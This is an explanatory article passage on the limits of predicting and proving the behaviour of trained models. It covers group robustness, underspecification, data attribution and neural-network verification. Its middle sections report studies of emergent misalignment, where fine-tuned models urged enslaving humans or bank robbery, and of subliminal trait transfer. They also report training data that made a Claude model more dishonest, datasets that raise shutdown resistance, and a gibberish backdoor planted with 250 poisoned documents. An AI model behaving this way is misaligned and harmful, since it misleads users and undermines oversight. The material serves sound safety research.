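In the clinic example, group B is also a tenth of the total, but the model is wrong about only a tenth of that group. A random sample of 20 patients has only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If it does include one, the mistake will look like an isolated error unless the tester has recorded each patient's group.

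A random sample can be even less informative about wrong labels and shortcuts, because it contains the same ones as the rest of the data. Every Mount Sinai X-ray was a genuine image of a patient. The problem was the link between hospital and disease across the whole collection, and someone had to think of comparing hospitals to find it.

Using data from a single hospital would not have removed such links. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department ones without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. Zech and colleagues learned afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one set of images had inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

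*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method closer to a materials test, in which each detector checks a dataset for one particular shortcut. If a detector for image sharpness can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method cannot rule out shortcuts for which nobody has built a detector.

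### What the remedies need to know

Collecting more data helps if developers know what is missing. In the clinic example, the cut-off would stay at 50 if developers added a million patients in the same proportions, or if they recruited extra patients from group B until the group made up 49 per cent of the data. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained on two hospitals scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on either one (0.725 and 0.756), but adding the second hospital's data also introduced a shortcut that inflated the internal score. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that more data do not necessarily prevent shortcuts, and recommends checking the data before training.

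Developers can also leave the data unchanged and adjust how much each example counts, which is called reweighting. If each patient in group B counts nine times, the two groups have equal influence, and every cut-off from 40 to 50 gives the same weighted error. With any larger weight, the cut-off drops to 40 and the mistakes fall on group A instead of group B.

A third approach minimises the error of whichever group is worst off. In the clinic example, this puts the cut-off at 45, where both groups have an error of 5 per cent.

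| Method, with group B at 10% of patients | Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the average | 50 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Count group B more than nine times | 40 | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Minimise the worst group's error | 45 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Use a cut-off for each group | 50 and 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Equalizing errors across the groups here produces five times as many mistakes overall. Using a separate cut-off for each group avoids this increase, but the clinic then needs to know each patient's group when making the decision as well as during training.

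The groups can also be sets of problems instead of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts a language model's training problems by difficulty and focuses training on the group where the model performs worst, so that common and easy problems do not dominate.

Minimising the worst group's error can go wrong if one group's labels are unreliable, as *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains. Suppose 30 per cent of group B's labels are wrong at random. Its measured error is then at least 30 per cent at any cut-off, so it looks like the worst-off group. The method therefore sets the cut-off at 40, which is perfect for group B but gives group A an error of 10 per cent. The paper proposes comparing a model with the best possible prediction for each group, so that the model is not penalised for unavoidable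 noise.

When developers lack group labels, they can train on the examples with the highest losses. They still have to assume a minimum size for the smallest group, as *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) makes explicit. If they assume it makes up at least a tenth of the data, training minimises the average loss over the tenth of examples with the highest losses. That average is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a tenth or more of the data.

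This method does not help in the clinic example if the loss only counts mistakes. At a cut-off of 50, mistakes affect 1 per cent of all patients, or 10 per cent of the worst-served tenth. At 45, they affect 5 per cent of all patients, or 50 per cent of the worst-served tenth, so the method keeps the cut-off at 50. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* reports good results in practice with a related method, but warns that corrupted examples can easily resemble a minority group.

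None of these methods corrects a label that is wrong for everyone or for a whole group. To correct such a label, developers need a better one to compare it with. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case of health costs with a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, or 3 per cent of the data. This was enough to compare costs with chronic conditions as possible labels and identify the less biased one. The method needed records of both race and illness.

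Testing each group separately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, reveals gaps but does not correct them. The tester has to choose the groups in advance and find enough people in each. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a collection of 1,270 faces would average about one face per group.

Testers also have to decide which errors to compare. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research that found no single measure of fairness can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. With the British police software set to a threshold of 0.8, Asian people had 100 times the false-match rate of White people. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but when the person was in the database, the software found 98 per cent of Asian people and 91 per cent of White people.

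## Why the effects of training data are hard to foresee

Two networks trained on the same dataset may score the same on every test and still behave differently in use, even if a developer has balanced the groups in the dataset and corrected its labels. This happens when the data fit more than one rule that a network could learn, which researchers call underspecification.

Suppose a model has to recognise ripe tomatoes by colour and softness. The colour x₁ is 1 for red and 0 for green, and the softness x₂ is 1 for soft and 0 for hard. The model calculates

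a·x₁ + b·x₂

and calls the tomato ripe if the result is above 0.5. In the training data, every ripe tomato is red and soft, and every unripe one is green and hard. The loss is then zero whenever a + b = 1. A model can go by colour alone (a = 1, b = 0), by softness alone, or by any blend of the two, and a held-out test set with the same kinds of tomato can't tell these models apart.

The starting values determine which blend training produces. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. A model that starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0 ends at 0.6 and 0.4, while one that starts at a = 0 and b = 0.2 ends at 0.4 and 0.6. Given a soft tomato of a variety that stays green, the first model calculates 0.4 and classifies it as unripe, and the second calculates 0.6 and classifies it as ripe. Developers normally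 set the starting values at random, so chance determines which of these answers a model gives.

This differs from learning a shortcut. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, recognising the hospital raised a network's score, so any network that fitted those data well would have learned to do it. With the tomatoes, a network would score equally well using either feature. A few green but ripe tomatoes in the training data would settle which one it should use, but the developer would have to think of including them.

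### Fifty copies of one model

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for this effect in the kind of networks companies then used. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number the software uses to generate starting values and other random choices.

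On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score did not usefully predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. Two copies typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the standard images, and on 51 per cent of a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings.

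More training data raised the scores but did not remove the variation between copies. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on a far bigger image collection, averaged 86.2 per cent on the standard test (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 46.2 per cent on images with altered contrast (standard deviation 1.9 points).

The team found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model. They trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the copies matched people's judgements about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between how strongly a copy associated each job with women and the share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

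These models are now old and small, but current chatbots show a related ambiguity. Their developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, but the examples rarely show where that behaviour should stop. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was wrong, then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the right answer. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered the behaviour of correcting a user. Another Claude model treated a parent's worried message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

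### Bad code and bad advice

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. This effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, did not appear when the training requests included a statement that the flawed code was for a class on computer security. In the version published in Nature in 2026, they report malicious answers in up to half of cases, depending on the model.

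Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. A model that had learned to give bad advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

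The effect has limits. Wang and colleagues mostly used answers that a model had written on request. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on 200 good examples was enough to remove the effect from a model that had been trained on insecure code.

Such quick cures may partly depend on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it stayed cured when they trained it on risky advice again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of equal length, retraining on risky advice made the model go wrong again.

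The content of training data can also be a misleading guide to its effects. *Position* (2026), a position paper on how researchers study misalignment, reports that after models were fine-tuned on harmless but unusual tastes, about 5 per cent of their coherent answers counted as misaligned. Another team had found roughly the same rate after training on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models on 13 datasets and found that susceptibility to misalignment varied widely, with no clear relation to model size.

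One of two competing explanations is that the bad examples in the fine-tuning data push the model towards playing a villain. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that is active in text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the damage is ordinary generalisation and is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran it on the training prompts and 822 other prompts, and measured how far its internal values for each of the other prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model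 and dataset. That figure slightly overstates how well the method predicts harm, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from whichever layer worked best. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the effect even though the content stayed the same.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar by varying topic and task separately. A model that had learned to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarise medical texts badly. A safety tester who checked only other medical questions would therefore miss the bad tutoring in finance.

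Ordinary training data can have unforeseen effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset of business skills and found after release that this data had made the model more dishonest.

### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which a reader would see no sign of it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*, and found that misalignment could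 pass between models in the same way.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal values in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can imitate those picks most easily by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. A student that started as a different model represents concepts by different directions, so training on the same numbers does not make it favour owls. This fits the earlier finding that the trait passes on mainly when the teacher and student begin as the same model.

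The explanation also helps predict which preferences students will pick up from numbers. Blank and colleagues added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to a model and measured how far its preferences moved. The size of this change had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly students picked up each preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the shift nor training on the numbers had an effect. Peacocks did not fit this pattern at first, but students learned that preference too when they trained for longer.

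The effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ties it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. When the preference being passed on was for wolves, students mentioned a wolf in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights instead. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. Some students named wolves in 98 per cent of answers under the instruction they had trained with, but in under 1 per cent when the instruction named a different model and company.

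These experiments used small open models, and OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may not explain the results that Cloud and colleagues got with that service. Demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out, so a stray list of numbers is unlikely to change a model.

Many developers train new models on the outputs of older ones. Askin and colleagues tested a version in which the student model writes its own text and a misaligned teacher model only scores each token. The student picked up more of the misalignment this way than when it learned from text the teacher had written. The choice of data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined where it showed up most. Someone who inspected only the text would therefore miss the source of the misalignment.

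### A few hundred documents

In the clinic example, a group had no influence on the cut-off until it made up half of the patients. But a network can learn a rule from a far smaller share of its training data if the rule applies to inputs that the network can distinguish from all others.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to change a language model's behaviour (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using planted documents that taught the harmless behaviour of producing gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the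 smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer. Instead, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter, at least for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest current models are about 200 times bigger than that. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another planted behaviour, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the training data. While such a behaviour remains, a model tested without the trigger phrase appears normal.

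### Forecasting the average

Developers can forecast one result of training well. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling both reduces the predicted loss to 1.89. Later researchers revised the constants but kept the form. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

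The loss here is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical p of about 14 per cent, and 1.89 to about 15 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the model will flatter its users. OpenAI's forecasts of particular abilities were less dependable. On one test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

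A model's average loss can stay almost the same while almost any single behaviour changes. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in a million, and training cuts the probability the model gives the right token from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The loss on that token rises by ln(900), or 6.8, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000068. In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models, the planted documents made up 1.6 tokens in a million.

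Forecasts for fine-tuning have a similar gap. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses statistics of the dataset and a short trial run to predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, but warns against using the method as a safety filter.

### Tracing an output back to its examples

If developers could tell which examples cause which outputs, they could remove the harmful examples. The simplest method is to delete one example, retrain the model and compare the results. This is far too slow for a large dataset, and random variation between training runs can hide the example's effect. If one example changes accuracy on pixelated images by 0.1 percentage points, that is much less than the variation from retraining with a new random seed, which had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in D'Amour and colleagues' study. To measure the example's effect with a standard error of 0.05 points, a developer would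 have to train about 4,600 networks with the example and as many without it.

Researchers therefore estimate an example's influence from a single training run, usually from how it changed the model's parameters. *f-INE* (2025) tested three widely used methods of this kind and found that their scores changed considerably when the same data arrived in a different order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that a method should predict how an example changes the whole range of models a dataset can yield, rather than its effect in a single run.

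The instability persists in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested a method for finding the attempts that had taught a model a given behaviour. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, one version of the method scored 0.62 on one set of attempts, but on a fresh set from the same model it scored 0.53, which was indistinguishable from guessing. A much cruder measure, the probability the model had assigned to its own words, did at least as well.

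Research on narrower questions has produced more consistent results. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training text behind one known mechanism, which continues repeated patterns, and its rankings of that text hardly changed between random seeds. Murray and colleagues had some success by looking for patterns across many training examples instead of individual examples. They studied Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, and traced many of its odd behaviours to simple causes, such as a previously unnoticed correlation in one dataset. In both cases, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain.

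### Forecasting side effects before training

Some effects of training data are unsurprising. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the data lowered misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised them. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

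In early 2026, *From Data to Behavior* proposed forecasting the less obvious effects of training data, and argued that neither people nor leading AI models could predict them by reading the data. Later results are somewhat better. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled over 5,000 questions of the form "if this model trains on this dataset, will this fault become clearly more common?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, such as deception and flattery.

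Leading models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability did poorly, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into steps. One AI model reads through the dataset and reports anything corrupting in it. A second step rates how strongly the data push towards the fault in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often that fault appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. This method reached an AUC of 0.80 on models and datasets not used to fit the formula.

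This is a real but modest advance. The fault appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases. A forecaster who always answered "22 per cent" would have an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the new method. Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to clean a dataset, models trained on it did better on such questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. They trained models only by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and they had deliberately added bad behaviour to many of the datasets.

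Ye and colleagues used software to search for small datasets that look ordinary to AI judges but raise the rate of some unrelated behaviour in models trained on them, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. The search found 6,575 such datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the effects also appeared in other models. Of the datasets whose effect was hardest to guess, 53 per cent produced it in all five of the other models tested.

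Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read samples and picked the likely effect from a list of eight. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets had several of the effects. A leading AI model scored 86 per cent, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two thirds of the datasets. When the only correct answer was the effect that the search had aimed for, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the AI model 57, against 12.5 for guessing. The search had favoured datasets with surprising effects, so these scores are weak evidence of how predictable the effects of ordinary data are. But they show that a dataset can contain clues that experts miss and a machine can find. Some of the effects vanished when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

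### Random, chaotic or not yet understood

People often call trained systems unpredictable, in several senses. Training involves chance, but developers can measure the odds. The 50 copies trained by D'Amour and colleagues give good grounds to forecast that a fifty-first would probably score between 15 and 24 per cent on the pixelated images, though nobody could say where in that range it would fall without training it.

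In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes have little in common. The tomato model is not chaotic, since the difference between its two parameters stays the same throughout. Larger networks can be sensitive to small differences early in training. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same data in different orders. The pairs generally reached separate solutions if the orders differed from the very start, but if the orders began to differ somewhat later, a network with parameters halfway between theirs worked as well as either. Some behaviour stays similar even where the parameters diverge, since the 50 copies scored within a fraction of a point of each other on the standard test.

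Much of the surprise therefore comes from ignorance, which research has already begun to reduce. Subliminal learning was a mystery in 2025, but a year later Blank and colleagues could predict which animal preferences would transfer. *The Opacity of Descent* is more pessimistic, arguing that what training finds is "structurally resistant to predictive intuition" and that researchers understand it only afterwards. This may be right about intuition, but scaling laws predict the loss without giving anyone an intuition for it. A forecaster could likewise predict the effects of training data accurately while training-opacity, in Søgaard's sense, remained complete.

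By late 2026, developers can closely forecast a large model's average loss. They can also predict whether a small dataset will make a specified fault more common, and roughly which kinds of question will trigger it, better than chance but with many errors. They cannot predict which behavior a single training run will produce when the data are consistent with several. Nor has anyone shown that these methods work for the full training of a leading model, which involves many datasets and stages, or for faults that nobody has thought to specify. Dishonesty is an obvious fault to check for, so a forecaster might have caught the problem with Claude Opus 4.7, but only if someone had thought to check a dataset about business skills for it.

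## What can be proved about a trained network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so researchers can try to prove statements about it even if nobody could have predicted what training would produce. A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. A certificate requires a specification as exact as the 162 kNm that the floor beam has to resist.

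### Rules for an aircraft and rules for a camera

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It scores five advisories (no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

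In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules that these networks should obey. One rule covers an aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both at high speed. For every such combination of inputs, the network must not give "no turn needed" the lowest score. A pilot could judge whether that rule is sensible. But the ten rules don't apply to many situations. Each rule also checks only one advisory at a time, so a network could obey all ten and still issue a series of turns that ends in a collision.

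Katz and colleagues could write these rules because each input is a quantity with a meaning, whereas a camera image has no entry for "distance to the nearest pedestrian". Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, argue that trained models lack a requirements specification, and propose writing one for the test data. In their example, 40 per cent of the test cases are on fine days and 10 per cent on rainy nights, and the system has to recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night. Testers can check this requirement, but nobody can prove it from the weights, because it does not define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think very high reliability is achievable for ordinary software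 because it has specifications, but unlikely for trained models, partly because they have none.

Researchers who want proofs about image networks therefore use a stand-in called local robustness. They take one image x that the network labels correctly and choose a small number ε. The network is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than ε

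Here f(x) is the label. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε is often 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The largest ε for which the statement holds is the maximal safe radius. Local robustness replaces the requirement "recognise pedestrians" with "if this picture shows a pedestrian, so does every picture almost identical to it". Any reasonable specification would include this second requirement, but it would also cover pedestrians in other pictures.

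### Small changes with large effects

Many networks fail even this modest requirement. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light. Changing one pixel to green made the network label the light as green. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave an influential explanation of how many tiny changes can add up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, three for each pixel. Suppose a network calculates a score by adding up these values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every other value by the same amount. The picture looks unchanged, but the score rises by

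150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.015. A tester who adds random noise to images could run many tests without finding the problem. This arithmetic shows why having many inputs makes a network vulnerable, although real networks are not simple sums and the arithmetic does not explain the single green pixel.

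The beam's margin protects it because small errors have small effects and extra strength makes it safer. An image network has no comparable margin. Its designer does not know in advance how much a change of 1/255 can matter, and no direction of change is generally safe, since brightening a picture can make it easier or harder to label correctly. A high score for the right label gives little protection if an invisible change can move that score by 5.9.

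Finding an adversarial example for an image proves that a network is not robust at that image, but a failed search does not prove that the network is robust there, because a better search might find one.

### Working through a proof

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The cutoff at zero is usually called ReLU. The input x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the specification is that y must never exceed 0.6. Trying a thousand values of x would give evidence that the network meets this specification, but not proof.

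Interval arithmetic is the simplest method of proof. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have:

1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

These bounds are correct, but the upper bound, 1, is more than 0.6, so the proof fails. The bound is this high because it combines the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other, which would require x to be 1 and at most 0.5 at the same time.

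Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is more than 0.5, the second unit is on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In each case the network computes a straight-line formula and y never exceeds 0.5, so the specification holds.

Sometimes a better bound makes splitting unnecessary. For any number α from 0 to 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Using this for the second unit gives

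y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

which is at most 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, as before. With α = 0.5 it is 0.75, and with α = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the specification without any splitting. The best current tools search for good values of α with the same kind of small steps that training uses to adjust weights.

Straight-line bounds are not always enough. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use a small example with two inputs from 0 to 1 and the output (x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A zonotope, a shape that keeps track of how the units depend on the same inputs, gives an output range of 0 to 3. Splitting the problem into two cases shows that the true range is 0 to 2, because the output is 2x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) has a similar example, in which one zonotope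 cannot prove the property but two can.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish *sound* verification methods, which never report a false property as proved, from *complete* ones, which always reach a yes or no. Interval arithmetic is sound but often returns "unknown". The strongest tools use branch and bound, which starts with bounds on the whole region that are quick to compute. If those bounds fail to prove the property, the method splits the region or the state of a unit and repeats the process on each piece until every piece is proved or one yields a counterexample.

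A network with n units that can each be on or off has up to 2ⁿ pieces, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within a small region of inputs, most units stay on or stay off and don't need to be split into separate cases, so it is much easier to verify how a network responds to tiny changes in an input than to large ones.

A better method is unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. One reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle made up of clauses such as "a or b". Let a and b be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 if a or b is true and 0 if neither is. A network can add up one such expression for each clause, and its output can equal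 the number of clauses exactly when all the clauses can be true together. A method that was fast for every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out fast proofs for networks that people want to use.

### What the tools can settle

An annual competition measures the progress of verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The year before, eight teams entered and the main part had 16 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

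The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the problems. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on seven of the sets show how much depends on the network and the property:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
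| Labelling photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Labelling photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Labelling photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has improved. When Katz and colleagues first checked their rules, a single problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. A quarter of the properties were false. For each of these, the tools also produced five numbers that an engineer can examine, giving the distance, angles and speeds at which the network breaks the rule.

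VGGNet16's parameter count of 138 million is harder to interpret, because it overstates the difficulty of some of its problems. The 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a one-pixel change leaves the prover very little to cover. VGGNet16 also dates from 2014, and Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters.

A network's small size is also a poor guide to whether its properties can be proved. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller than VGGNet16, but no tool proved any of their 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. These networks round their internal values to 1 or −1, and most of the problems allowed changes larger than one brightness step.

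Some sets are designed to make the permitted changes more realistic. In one, the change is a movement of the camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far less than the vibration of any moving robot. In another, a second neural network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the proof covers every image it can generate. The tools settled all 72 of those problems. The proof doesn't show whether the generated images match real slanted handwriting, which is a question of validation.

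The sentence filter has a similar gap. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small filter labels that list. The proposers drew a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, and the filter had to accept every point in the box. It failed for 61 per cent of the boxes. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so some of these failures may never occur in use.

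### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which includes reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, had 955 such answers, and its author traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches would miss them.

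The vision transformer results show why such hidden counterexamples are useful. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all problems with easily found counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could also have scored 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

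Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, and the rounding can depend on the order of the arithmetic. An input very close to the limit may therefore violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the same software, which made the verdicts repeatable but still dependent on that software.

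A better safeguard, which the organisers have made a long-term goal, would be for each tool to write out its proof so that a small separate program can check every step. This would also help with tools that AI systems write. Vibecheck, which came second with no incorrect answers in the main part, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If a trusted checker accepted Vibecheck's proof, people could rely on the result without trusting Claude or reading Vibecheck's code.

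### The cost of being provable

Ordinary training rarely produces a network with strong certificates, so developers include the bounds in the loss. The network then learns to label the training images correctly and to keep the bounds narrow. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, supplied six image networks trained this way. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

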